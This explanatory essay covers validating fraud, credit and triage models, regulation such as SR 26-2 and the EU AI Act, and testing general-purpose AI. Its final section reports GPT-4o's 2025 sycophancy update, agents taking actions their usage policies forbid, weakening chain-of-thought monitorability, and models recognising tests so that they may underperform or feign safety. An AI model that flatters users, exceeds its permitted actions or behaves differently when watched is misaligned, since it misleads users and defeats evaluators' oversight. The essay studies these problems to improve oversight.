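Hospitals often can't experiment. If doctors withdraw life support because they expect no recovery, nobody learns whether the patient would have recovered. For such patients, *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) uses experts' judgements of what would have happened. These judgements are imperfect, but using them is better than leaving the patients out of the evaluation.

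### A small rise in false alarms

Overall accuracy is almost useless for monitoring a fraud-detection model, because fraud is rare. Suppose a bank handles a million payments a day, including 1,000 fraudulent ones. The model flags 800 of the frauds, and the bank's reviewers can check 3,000 alerts a day. Then drift raises the share of legitimate payments that the model flags from 0.2% to 0.5%. If the model still catches 800 frauds, daily alerts rise from about 2,800 to 5,800, far more than the reviewers can check, but accuracy falls only from 99.8% to 99.5%.

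| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Frauds flagged | 800 | 800 |
| Legitimate payments flagged | 1,998 | 4,995 |
| Total alerts | 2,798 | 5,795 |
| Share of alerts that are fraud | 29% | 14% |
| Frauds that reach a reviewer | 800 | 414 |
| Overall accuracy | 99.78% | 99.48% |

Accuracy falls by 0.3 percentage points, but the number of frauds that reach a reviewer falls by almost half. This assumes that reviewers take alerts in no particular order and that payments with unreviewed alerts go through. A program that approved every payment would be 99.9% accurate. Instead of accuracy, the bank should watch the number of alerts, the share that turn out to be fraud, and how many expire before review.

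Expiry matters most for instant payments. In Brazil's Pix system, a bank can hold a suspicious transfer for only 30 minutes by day or 60 at night, and a completed transfer can't be reversed. Zeimarani, Khatib and colleagues (2026) simulated the system in *PixSim*, using central bank data. Under one fixed rule, 52% of alerts expired unreviewed. Scheduling the same staff hours for the times when alerts arrived cut this to 2%. With a full team, the fixed rule did better than one that took the length of the queue into account, but halving the team removed that advantage. Several of the simulation's settings are assumptions.

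Real fraud can also be much rarer than in the example. In Pix, 0.0056% of transfers led to an accepted complaint, although this leaves out unreported fraud. At that rate, a million payments contain 56 frauds, and flagging 0.2% of legitimate payments produces at least 35 false alarms for each fraud.

### What rules still do

Some decisions shouldn't depend on a risk estimate. Zeimarani and colleagues describe a Brazilian regulation that limits transfers from a personal account to R$1,000 between 8 p.m. and 6 a.m., unless the customer has raised the limit. This restricts how much a thief can take, even if the theft closely imitates the customer's habits. Since September 2025, a bank that has marked a user as involved in fraud must also reject all of that user's Pix payments except refunds, even if a model rates a payment as safe.

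Platforms still use file hashes to find exact copies of known illegal images. People have already confirmed that these images are illegal, so nobody has to review a match. Platforms need a classifier to find altered copies and new images.

In triage, a rule can handle *red flags*, signs that always call for urgent attention, such as a mention of suicide. Such rules are safest if they can only raise a case's urgency.

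Rules are also the quickest response to a new attack. If thieves start testing stolen cards with $1.07 donations to one charity, the fraud team can block those donations within minutes. Retraining the model may take weeks because it requires confirmed outcomes and tests before release. The emergency rule should have an expiry date, because it also blocks honest donors.

### Sampling on both sides of the line

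A rule with a threshold needs checking too. Banks usually check the thresholds in their money-laundering rules by *above-the-line and below-the-line testing*. Suppose a rule flags any transfer of $5,000 or more to a new payee for review. Analysts investigate a random 200 transfers between $5,000 and $6,000, which the rule flags, and 200 between $4,000 and $5,000, which it doesn't.

If the reviewers find seven frauds above the threshold and six below it, the threshold isn't separating risky transfers from safe ones, and the bank should consider lowering it. If they find seven above and none below, the threshold is probably reasonable. But finding no fraud in 200 transfers still allows a fraud rate of up to about 1.5%, so if 4,000 transfers a month fall in the lower band, as many as 60 could be fraudulent. If there are almost no frauds in either band, the bank could raise the threshold and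 give the reviewers' time to other alerts.

The same method works for a model's cut-off. If the rule or model blocks payments, the bank has to release some of those above the cut-off to find out whether they were legitimate.

### When overlays contradict each other

Each overlay usually has a good reason when someone adds it. Suppose a bank's model has three:

- Accept payments from customers of more than five years who have never disputed a charge.
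- Decline purchases of more than $500 from gift-card sellers.
- Send any payment that the model scores above 0.8 to a reviewer.

A loyal customer buys $600 of gift cards, and the model scores the payment at 0.85. All three rules apply and each gives a different result, so the outcome depends on which rule has priority. A table of combinations, like the one for ONCOCIN's chemotherapy rules, would have exposed the conflict before the third rule went live. The bank also has to recheck the third rule whenever it retrains the model, because the new model may give a score of 0.8 to different payments.

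Overlays also duplicate one another. *A Tree-based Approach for Detecting Redundant Business Rules* (2017) reports that 73 of 145 rules for validating financial data overlapped with others. Aparício and colleagues used a search program to find unneeded fraud rules at two online merchants. At one, the program switched off about half of 193 rules while aiming to keep at least 95% of the fraud detection. At the other, it switched off about 80% without increasing false alarms. The researchers worked for Feedzai, which sells fraud-detection software, but they tested the reduced rule sets on later months of real payments.

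Judging each rule separately is misleading because rules can depend on each other. One rule may add cards to a blacklist and another may decline cards on that list. If someone deletes the first because it rarely catches fraud directly, the second no longer catches new cards. The bank should instead rerun past payments with the rule switched off, rebuilding any blacklists without it, and count the decisions that change. Even a rule that changes none may be worth keeping on file, since criminals retry old attacks.

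### Hybrids against models alone

In the same study, the system missed too much fraud when every optional rule was switched off. Tan, Ma and Zhang (2026) give a more detailed comparison in *SR-Fraud*, where they tested their own design on payments at the cryptocurrency company Coinbase. A language model rates each payment's risk from 1 to 5, and the system blocks those rated 4 or 5. Rules can change the outcome only for borderline ratings, by blocking some 3s and releasing some 4s.

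Once a week, a language model analyzes past errors and suggests new rules. An ordinary program then tests them against confirmed outcomes. It accepts a blocking rule only if, on a cautious estimate, the extra payments the rule blocks are fraudulent more often than those the fraud model already blocks. The table compares results using Claude Sonnet 4.6 with those of a boosted-tree model that was never retrained. Differences are in percentage points.

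| System | Share of blocks that were fraud | Share of fraud caught | Share of fraud caught, by value | Payments blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees, retrained periodically | +4.2 | +4.1 | +3.9 | 5.0% |
| Language model alone | −0.9 | +5.0 | −7.6 | 6.0% |
| Language model with free-text notes on past errors | −13.3 | +23.5 | +26.1 | 14.8% |
| Language model with tested rules | +4.5 | +12.3 | +11.7 | 6.1% |

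The tested rules improved on the language model alone in every respect while blocking almost the same number of payments. The free-text notes made the model block far too many payments, and the share blocked reached 32% and 41% with two other language models. The hybrid caught significantly more fraud than the retrained trees, but about the same share of its blocks were right.

The rules and the language model also had different strengths. When a burst of 206 small frauds arrived in the eighth week, the model alone caught 38 percentage points more of them than the original trees did. The model alone caught 16 points fewer of the 55 largest frauds than the trees did, but the model combined with the rules caught 11 points more.

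The test covered 16,140 payments from one company, and the researchers kept all the fraudulent payments but only some of the legitimate ones. The share of payments blocked would therefore differ in ordinary use. The language model also took more than a second per payment, so the design is meant for doubtful cases that a faster system has picked out.

Neither study tested hand-written rules alone. In *RIFF*, Martins, Bravo and colleagues (2024), most of them also at Feedzai, extracted short sets of rules from decision trees. These rules beat expert-tuned rules when false alarms had to stay low, and they often matched the original trees. So the weakness of the old rule systems may lie more in tuning by hand than in the rule format.

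### Reviewers who follow the model

Most hybrids send doubtful cases to a person. *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) measured what this achieves. Three professional fraud analysts reviewed real purchases from an online retailer, mostly ones whose scores were too high to approve automatically and too low to refuse automatically. About 15% of the purchases were fraudulent. The analysts judged 500 purchases under each condition. The last column covers three explanation tools, including SHAP and LIME.

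| | Purchase details only | With the model's score | With score and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time per purchase | 79 seconds | 51 seconds | 58 to 67 seconds |
| Passed to a senior analyst | 5.9% | 2.2% | 2.6% to 3.2% |
| Legitimate purchases declined | 18.7% | 12.0% | 8.0% to 12.1% |
| Fraud caught | 48.6% | 49.3% | 38.4% to 40.5% |

The score made the analysts faster and reduced their mistakes about honest customers, but they still caught only about half of the fraud. The explanations slowed them down without improving their decisions, and the lower detection rates in the last column could be due to chance. Meaningless explanations, based on details such as the last digits of an internet address, worked about as well as real ones. Practice may explain part of the gain in speed, because there were only three analysts and they saw the conditions in much the same order.

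Reviewers may also accept a wrong answer that they would have avoided on their own. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. The researchers invented the suggestions and made 12 of the last 40 wrong, so the experiment shows how radiologists respond to bad advice but not how often a real tool would mislead them. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports another simulated study, of 223 health professionals, in which wrong advice reduced accuracy below what people achieved without help.

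People don't always defer to algorithms. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. The evidence was much weaker when experts did tasks from their own work, perhaps because paid online participants have little reason to check the advice. *Man and machine* (2026) reports that people in courts often override the algorithm, but only some judges do better than it does. Review works only if reviewers override the right cases, so frequent overrides don't prove that it is working. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) cites an experiment in which people overseeing an algorithm were less likely to step in when its recommendations were least accurate.

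A bank can test its reviewers by mixing in old cases with known outcomes, including some that the model got wrong, and counting how many of the model's errors they correct. It can also ask them to decide a sample of live cases before they see the score. Reviewers also need enough time. The 2,798 daily alerts in the earlier example take about 40 hours of work at 51 seconds each. If the number rises to 5,795 and the team tries to clear them all in the same hours, each alert gets 25 seconds, less than a third of the time the retailer's analysts took when they had no score.

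## Deciding who must review the system independently

The fraud analysts and radiologists described above checked one decision at a time. Someone also has to check the system itself, and its developers are badly placed to do so because they chose the data, the label and the method. Whether anyone else has to review it depends mostly on how regulators classify the system.

When a large US bank replaces its four-line loan policy with boosted trees, its software comes under the federal guidance on reviewing models. If the bank later replaces the trees with a language model, the guidance no longer covers the software, even though the software makes the same decisions about the same people.

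### Effective challenge

In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued joint guidance on managing the risks of models. Bankers call it SR 11-7, its Federal Reserve number. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation adopted it in 2017. On 17 April 2026 the three agencies replaced it with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). In a companion bulletin, *Model Risk Management* (2026), the OCC also withdrew its 1997 guidance on examining credit scoring models.

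Both versions rely on a practice called *effective challenge*, in which objective experts analyse a model critically and get it changed where necessary. The experts need enough knowledge to find the faults, enough independence to report them and enough standing to have them fixed. Suppose a reviewer notices that the lender has no repayment records for anyone with a credit score below 620. If the head of lending can overrule the reviewer and use the model on those applicants anyway, the reviewer lacks the standing that effective challenge requires.

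Validation under SR 26-2 has three components:

- *Conceptual soundness* concerns the design, including the assumptions and the choice of data. A reviewer of the lender's model would ask whether "90 days behind within two years" is a sensible definition of default.
- *Outcomes analysis* compares the model's output with what happened. If the model gave 10,000 borrowers an average default risk of 3% and 450 of them defaulted instead of about 300, someone has to find out why.
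- *Ongoing monitoring* checks whether the model still works as products, customers and markets change.

A model can pass one kind of review and fail another. The asthma rule from the pneumonia project would have passed outcomes analysis on hospital records, and only someone who examined the design could have found the fault.

The agencies made some allowance for learned models. Boosted trees don't come with a theory of why people default, and the agencies accept that measuring interpretability or comparing the model with others may be more practical than evaluating a theory. SR 11-7 called for banks to review each model at least once a year, but SR 26-2 sets no interval. A bank may also use a model before validating it if the business need is urgent, provided that it considers suitable controls, such as limits on the model's use. The agencies now say that the quality of validation depends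 on its rigour, not on the reviewers' place in the organisation. That is reasonable, but an examiner can check whom reviewers report to much more easily than how rigorous their work is.

### What counts as a model

SR 26-2 defines a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to turn input data into quantitative estimates. The definition excludes simple arithmetic and also deterministic rule-based software that applies no such theory. The guidance therefore covers logistic regression, boosted trees and conventional neural networks, but not the four-line loan policy.

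Scorecards can fall on either side of this boundary. If an algorithm derived the points from past loans, the scorecard is a model. If experienced lenders chose the points, the bank can argue that it is only a set of rules, even if both scorecards assign the same points.

Australia's Robodebt scheme did great harm with simple arithmetic, by averaging people's incomes. If a bank averaged its customers' incomes in the same way, SR 26-2 would not cover the software. This exclusion makes sense if the danger lies in statistical estimates that nobody can check by reading, but that was not the danger in Robodebt. The agencies do expect a bank's general risk management to decide what controls the excluded software needs.

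The guidance also excludes generative AI and agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out tasks with some autonomy, because the agencies consider these models "novel and rapidly evolving". If a bank detected fraud with the hybrid that Coinbase's researchers tested, the language model would probably be outside the guidance as generative AI, and the bank could argue that the rules were outside it as deterministic software. Oddly, the guidance would still cover the boosted trees that the researchers used for comparison.

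The guidance is also meant mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and it binds none of them. The agencies state that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism". A footnote adds that the agencies can still act against violations of law, or unsafe or unsound practices, that result from managing model risk badly. An examiner therefore can't criticise a bank merely for departing from the guidance on validation, but may be able to if that departure leads to reckless lending. Recent policies may have made even that harder. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the Senate Banking Committee's top Democrat asked regulators to scrap recent policies that raise the threshold for criticising banks.

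### What followed for generative AI

In April the agencies promised to ask the public "in the near future" for information about banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. The OCC's *2026 Bulletins* (2026), a list that runs to 2 December, contains no such request.

On 4 November the OCC issued a framework to help its examiners evaluate banks' use of "super intelligence" (*Super Intelligence*, OCC, 2026). The agency took the term from a recent executive order and uses it to cover ordinary AI. The framework applies mostly to the generative and agentic systems that SR 26-2 leaves out. In it, the OCC suggests classifying a system by the consequences of failure, its power to act and the degree of human oversight, rather than by its technical sophistication. The OCC's example is that a simple rules-based agent with authority to start transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated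 model that only helps staff with drafting. This nearly reverses the approach in April, when being rule-based was enough to take software out of scope.

The OCC's framework doesn't require banks to have anything reviewed. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, notes that the framework sets no expectations for banks, and that a bank may adjust how independent its checks are depending on the use. The framework also comes from only one agency, and state agencies, which supervise about 79% of US banks, have their own material. Pape's *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (2026) reports that their umbrella group published questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use.

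Meanwhile, Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes (2026) report in *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say*, citing unnamed sources, that three top US regulators have been asking banks about advanced AI, including whether the banks can control increasingly autonomous systems. But banks that have to answer these questions don't necessarily have to let anyone test their models.

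### Credit, fraud and triage under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act also leaves out most hand-coded rules, because its definition of AI isn't meant to cover systems that only execute rules written by people. The Act's coverage of plain logistic regression is less clear. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on the definition appear to exclude some uses of the technique, so a lender with a traditional scorecard may not know whether the Act applies.

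For software that does count as AI, the Act's list of *high-risk* uses matters more than the technique. The list includes triaging emergency patients and evaluating people's creditworthiness, but not detecting financial fraud. The table compares the Act with the US guidance.

| System | SR 26-2 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written loan policy | Outside | Outside |
| Boosted trees that score loan applicants | Inside | High-risk |
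| Language model that scores loan applicants | Outside | High-risk |
| Boosted trees that score card payments for fraud | Inside | Not high-risk |
| Language model that scores card payments for fraud | Outside | Not high-risk |

High-risk status brings binding duties on data quality, documentation, accuracy, human oversight and other matters, but it doesn't always require an outside reviewer. A company that develops a credit-scoring system assesses its own compliance, through a procedure the Act calls internal control. Triage software can face a stricter check if it also counts as a medical device, because EU device law usually requires an independent certification company, known as a notified body, to assess software that informs diagnosis or treatment.

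None of the high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for the listed uses, but the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), they will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices.

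### Review by purpose in medicine and by size online

The FDA looks at what medical software is for, so replacing rules with a learned model doesn't by itself change whether a product needs review. If the software is a device and poses more than a low risk, the maker normally has to submit evidence to the agency before selling it. Often the maker has to show that the product is as safe and effective as one already on the market.

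The exemption for software that advises health professionals has four conditions. The software must not analyse medical images or signals, must work from other kinds of medical information, must support a professional's decision, and must let the professional review the basis for its recommendations. A program that reads lung scans is therefore a device even if it fully explains its recommendations. A chatbot that advises patients directly doesn't qualify either, because its user isn't a professional.

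In practice, software can reach patients without review even when its advice is urgent. Epic released its first sepsis model without FDA clearance, and the independent test at Michigan happened only because researchers at a customer's hospital chose to run it. Even with clearance, the model would still have needed local testing. The updated model needed very different alert levels at different hospitals, and a regulator that reviews a product once, before sale, can't set the level for each hospital.

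The EU's Digital Services Act bases the duty on size, requiring online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for an independent audit every year. The auditor can't have sold the company other services related to the subject of the audit in the previous 12 months, and can't audit the same company for more than ten years in a row. The company must give the auditor access to relevant data and premises. If the auditor's opinion isn't fully positive, the company has a month to adopt the recommended measures or explain why it won't.

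This is the strongest right of access among the regimes described here, and it applies whether a platform moderates with keywords, classifiers or prompts. But the auditor judges whether the company has met its duties under the Act, which sets no maximum error rate for moderation, so a platform could get a positive opinion and still take down many harmless posts. Smaller platforms need no audit, even if they run the same model.

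### Flexible guidance or binding review

The agencies' argument for flexible guidance is that practices that suit one bank may be ineffective at another. A full validation team would be expensive for a lender with one simple scorecard. Rules about method also become outdated, as when about 40% of the car industry's techniques for checking units of code turned out not to apply to a learned component.

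Excessive checking can also keep a worse system in place. The American Banker opinion article *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* says that SR 11-7 was designed to fight the risk of using bad models, while SR 26-2 takes account of the risk of not using models. If a bank keeps refusing every applicant who scores below 620 because validating a replacement costs too much, creditworthy people go without loans. The author attributes SR 26-2's exclusion of generative AI to the pace of the technology and doesn't think it lets banks leave such tools ungoverned.

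The case for binding review is that a system's mistakes can hurt other people more than the organization that uses it. SR 26-2 defines model risk as the potential for adverse *financial* consequences, which for a bank mostly means its own losses. When a bank wrongly refuses a loan, it loses a little profit, but the applicant may be unable to buy a house. The bank therefore has much more reason to look for borrowers it wrongly approved than for applicants it wrongly refused. Similarly, outside researchers with access to one hospital's records, not the vendor, showed that a widely used hospital score underrated Black patients' needs.

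Independent reviewers may also lose influence if managers know that ignoring them carries no penalty. Pape (2026), in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*, reports that federal agencies have spent the year putting agentic AI outside their guidance, and that state attorneys general want Congress to move in the opposite direction.

Much of the case for flexibility is an argument against prescribing methods. A law could require an independent review of every model used for consequential decisions, give reviewers the right to see what they need, and still let them choose the tests. The Digital Services Act comes fairly close to this. The cost to small lenders would still be a valid objection, and exempting lenders below a certain size would leave their applicants with less protection. A binding requirement also doesn't guarantee an independent review. The AI Act requires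 lenders' suppliers to assess credit models but lets them do it themselves, while SR 26-2 recommends independent experts but can't compel a bank to use them.

### Reviewing a model that the vendor won't show

Many banks and hospitals buy their models. In SR 26-2, the agencies acknowledge that a vendor may withhold its code, data or methods as proprietary, but they still consider it important to validate vendor products. A bank should try to understand the model's design, development data and performance, then monitor its results.

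A reviewer can do outcomes analysis without the code. The Michigan team used only the sepsis model's scores and the hospital's records to show that the model was much less accurate than Epic had reported. A bank can likewise run a vendor's credit model on its past loans. It should use loans whose outcomes became known only after the vendor built the model, because earlier outcomes may have entered the training data through a credit bureau.

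The bank can also test properties from outside. Suppose it takes 3,000 randomly chosen applications, adds one missed payment to each and finds that the estimated risk never falls. By the rule of three, it can be fairly confident that the model breaks this property for no more than about 0.1% of similar applicants. A verification program with access to the model's trees could try to prove the property for every applicant.

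Vendor secrecy most limits the bank's review of conceptual soundness. The bank can't check whether "default" includes people who paid late but in full unless the vendor discloses how it defined the label, and it can't tell which applicants' scores are extrapolations without knowing where the data came from. A vendor's own validation report may help, but the vendor chose what to include in it.

In September 2026 the agencies and the credit union regulator accepted some of this when they proposed new guidance on banks' relationships with outside companies. Morrison Foerster's *Banking Agencies Issue Proposed Updated Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026) explains that if a financial technology company can't share certain information, a bank may decide that other factors compensate. The bank would remain liable for what the company does on its behalf. The guidance would again be non-binding,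 and the agencies have extended the comment period to 16 December, according to Newsroom America's *Four Federal Regulators Extend Comment Period on Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026).

Whether another factor can compensate for missing information depends on what is missing. Good results on the bank's own recent loans can partly make up for not seeing the code, but a vendor's strong finances or long customer list can't, because neither is evidence about how the model treats an applicant.

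A small bank also has little bargaining power. On the day of that proposal, the regulators also proposed closer supervision of the companies that run banks' core systems. They said these companies sometimes give banks little transparency and can disrupt the banks' checks (Campbell, 2026, *Regulators propose new guidance on core providers*). Banks' trade groups have also asked for help. The Consumer Bankers Association's *Joint Trade TPRM Roundtable* (2026) calls on regulators to support standards and certification. It also discusses holding vendors to account through the Bank Service Company Act, which lets federal agencies examine companies that perform certain services for banks.

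A certifier with access to the code, the label and the training data could examine the design once for every customer, so the vendor would not have to disclose its secrets to hundreds of banks. Each bank would still have to test the model on its own applicants, and the certificate would not cover any version the certifier had not seen.

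## Applying these practices to general-purpose AI

A lender's model predicts one outcome from one kind of form, while a general-purpose model such as GPT or Claude may draft a contract, write software and give advice about a rash. Its developer can't list the possible inputs or name a single outcome for it to predict. Many of the practices used for credit and triage models still apply to it in a weaker form. But sampling also relies on a model behaving the same way whether or not anyone is testing it, and the most advanced language models, unlike credit models, often don't.

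### Behaviour documents as specifications

OpenAI and Anthropic publish documents, the Model Spec and Claude's Constitution, that set out how their models should behave. These count as specifications because they are separate from the models and anyone can judge the models against them.

Researchers can check model specifications for conflicts, as Suwa and colleagues did with ONCOCIN's chemotherapy rules. In *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning*, Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026) split the Model Spec into 405 rules, each with a condition and a required behaviour. Sections with more authority override those with less, so the researchers looked for conflicts only between rules of equal authority. Checking every pair would have taken more than 80,000 comparisons, so they sorted related rules into 32 groups and had a language model search each group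 for situations in which two rules apply and no response can satisfy both. The model reported 13 conflicts, and the researchers confirmed five.

One of the five arises when a user asks for explanatory comments on some code and wants only the code back. If the code contains a syntax error, the rule that the model should change only what the user asked it to change conflicts with the rule that code should normally run.

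This search costs about $11 per confirmed conflict, so a developer could afford to repeat it for every revision. It is less thorough than ONCOCIN's checker, which tried every combination of conditions. A language model reading prose can miss conflicts, and nobody knows how many are left. Xie and colleagues kept the rules in English because translating them into formal logic tends to lose distinctions such as the one between "should" and "must".

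OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't address. That is reasonable for a system with so many uses, but testers can't derive the right answer from a value as easily as from a rule, so the worked examples matter more. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't show what to do in difficult cases. Tests of the lender's 43% debt limit had the same weakness when they used only applicants at 20% and 50%.

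### How closely models follow their documents

*SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models, using one language model to write the prompts and another to judge the responses. Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged 84% on Anthropic's document and GPT-4.1 averaged 79% on OpenAI's. In *BMMS*, Rhodes and Singer (2026) looked separately at each document's hard constraints. They wrote four prompts for each constraint: a plain request, a realistic scenario, a borderline case and an attempt to pressure the model into violating it.

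| Model | Document | Prompts on which it broke a hard constraint | Hard constraints broken at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Model Spec | 58 of 160 (36%) | 71% |
| Claude Sonnet | Claude's Constitution | 3 of 87 (3%) | 9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude's Constitution | 0 of 88 | 0% |

Part of this gap comes from differences between the documents. Every model scored higher on Anthropic's document than on OpenAI's, including models from companies with no connection to either. The two Claude models broke OpenAI's hard constraints on about 19% of prompts. The GPT-4o version was also sixteen months older than the Model Spec it was scored against. But the much newer GPT-5.5 broke hard constraints on 31.7% of a smaller set of prompts, compared with 41.5% for GPT-4o.

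The measured failure rates also depend on the judge. On a sample of the answers, GPT-4o broke 35.0% of its hard constraints according to the original judge, and 22.5% and 42.5% with two other language models as judges. The ranking of the models hardly changed, so a buyer can use such tests to choose between models but shouldn't rely on the percentages. Even Haiku's clean record is limited evidence. If the 88 prompts were independent, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate would be 3.4%. But they came from about 22 rules, and if results for the same rule tend to be alike, the bound is nearer 13%.

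In Rhodes and Singer's screening, a model could keep or break 68% of the obligations in the developers' documents within a single response, but only 25% of those in rules on financial conduct. Most of the financial obligations apply to firms, so before a bank could test a model against them, someone would have to work out what they imply for the model.

Models may also follow written policies less closely when they act as agents. *Frontier agents don’t comply with standards, even when instructed to* reports that all 16 models tested took actions that their makers' usage policies forbid, at rates from 2% of runs (Opus 4.8) to 79% (Grok 4.3). A customer therefore can't count on a model to refuse whatever the policy prohibits. This isn't quite the same as ignoring a behaviour document, because usage policies are mainly addressed to customers.

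### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The Model Spec discourages sycophancy, including flattery and telling people what they want to hear. In April 2025, OpenAI nevertheless released an update to GPT-4o that validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive decisions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's first statement on the update, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The programmer Willison (2025) found that statement thin, but likened the company's longer account to a good post-mortem of a service outage.

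That account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One used people's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward in training. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The ratings probably made this worse, since people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. Sculley and colleagues' warning that changing anything changes everything applies here as much as it does to a credit model with one new input.

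| Check before release | What it covered or found |
|---|---|
| Automated tests of ability and behaviour | Generally good results, but no release test for sycophancy |
| Safety tests | Mostly harm by malicious users, and high-stakes topics such as suicide |
| Trial with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the new version |
| Hands-on sessions with expert testers | Some felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off |

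The trial was unlikely to expose the fault, because OpenAI judged the new version partly by the same kind of ratings that had helped cause the problem. Testing Epic's sepsis model on more records with Epic's own labels would have failed for the same reason. Only the expert testers noticed anything, and they had no numbers to support their concerns. OpenAI released the update because the trial had gone well, and later called the release the wrong decision.

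The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone on Friday. By Sunday the problem was clear. That night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. This part of change control worked because the company had kept a version to return to and was watching for trouble. But the two-day release left little time to learn from the first users before the rest got the update.

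A traceability table would have helped before release. Nobody can link the requirement on sycophancy to particular weights in GPT-4o, but OpenAI could have listed each requirement in the Model Spec beside the release test that covered it, and the table would have shown that sycophancy had no test. OpenAI has since promised to add sycophancy tests and to let behaviour problems block a release even when the only evidence is a tester's judgment.

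Those tests need to cover whole conversations. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), which includes checks for flattery, tested 15 models on both opening messages and longer conversations. All 15 failed at least one check in a larger share of the conversations than of the opening messages, partly because a conversation contains more replies. But the rankings also changed: Claude Opus 4.7 fell from fifth on opening messages to 11th on conversations, and Claude Opus 4.6 fell from sixth to 14th. More frequent flattery was one of the main reasons.

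### Safety cases and outside audits

US guidance on reviewing banks' models does not cover generative AI, so any duty to review a general-purpose model must come from another source. Developers have begun to borrow the *safety case* from older safety-critical industries. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) wrote safety case templates for autonomous systems that contain learned components. A claim such as "the system is adequately safe" is too vague to test, so the writer divides it into smaller claims until evidence can support or refute each one directly.

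The writer also has to record *defeaters*, which are reasons a claim might not hold. Suppose a developer claims that its model won't help with fraud, and cites a test in which the model refused all 3,000 fraudulent requests. If someone finds a phishing email that the model wrote, this rebuts the claim. If someone points out that all 3,000 requests were in English, the claim may still be true, but the test doesn't support it for other languages.

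A safety case can use whatever evidence suits the system, so it avoids the problem that Salay and colleagues found in the car industry's list of techniques. Its weakness is that the developer usually writes it and wants to release the model. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest preparing a counter-case, an attempt to refute the main claim, and an outsider is better placed than the developer to write it.

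OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle* (2026) calls the ability to monitor its models a "core pillar" of the company's safety cases. The same article concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they become more intelligent, which raises serious doubt about that part of the safety argument. Monitors can also look at a model's actions or its internal activity, so the argument can still hold, but it has to rely more on those sources.

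An Illinois law signed in July is the first US state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). How much these audits achieve will depend on what auditors can examine and what standard they apply. If they only confirm that a developer followed its own safety plan, a company with a weak plan could pass. Apollo Research (2026) notes that developers currently give outside evaluators access voluntarily. An evaluator who sees only a model's answers can still measure its error rate, as the Michigan team did with the sepsis model, provided the model behaves the same way during the test as in ordinary use.

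### Models that recognise a test

A credit model calculates the same score for an application whether it comes from a tester or a customer. Advanced language models, however, can often tell when they are being tested, an ability researchers call *evaluation awareness*. O'Brien, in *Evaluation Awareness*, writes that such a model might deliberately do badly on tests of dangerous abilities, or appear safer and more cooperative than it is.

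Hand-written software has also been used to cheat on tests. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software recognised an official emissions test and reduced pollution while the test lasted. People had written that code on purpose, and researchers later found it in the software. When a language model learns to recognise tests, no line of code corresponds to that behaviour, so researchers can't find it in the same way.

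Test awareness makes failure rates estimated from test samples unreliable. Suppose a model handles 30,000 test cases without a serious failure, which would normally put the 95% upper bound on its failure rate at 1 in 10,000. If it recognises 95% of the cases as tests and takes special care with them, only the other 1,500 are evidence about ordinary use, and the bound rises to 1 in 500. Testers who don't know which cases the model recognised can't calculate the corrected bound, and adding more cases of the same kind doesn't solve this.

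The error can also make a model look worse than it is. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, OpenAI, 2026) compared six models in safety tests and in similar situations from real use, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's true purpose shifted its performance substantially in one direction, and a false purpose shifted it in the other. Some of the low scores may therefore have occurred because the models misunderstood what the test was for.

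This is only partly reassuring. An error that can go in either direction is harder to correct than one that always makes the model look better, and the study doesn't rule out deliberate concealment. Apollo Research warns that a model capable of deception could behave well in tests and differently afterwards, and expects more capable models to be better at hiding that they have recognised a test.

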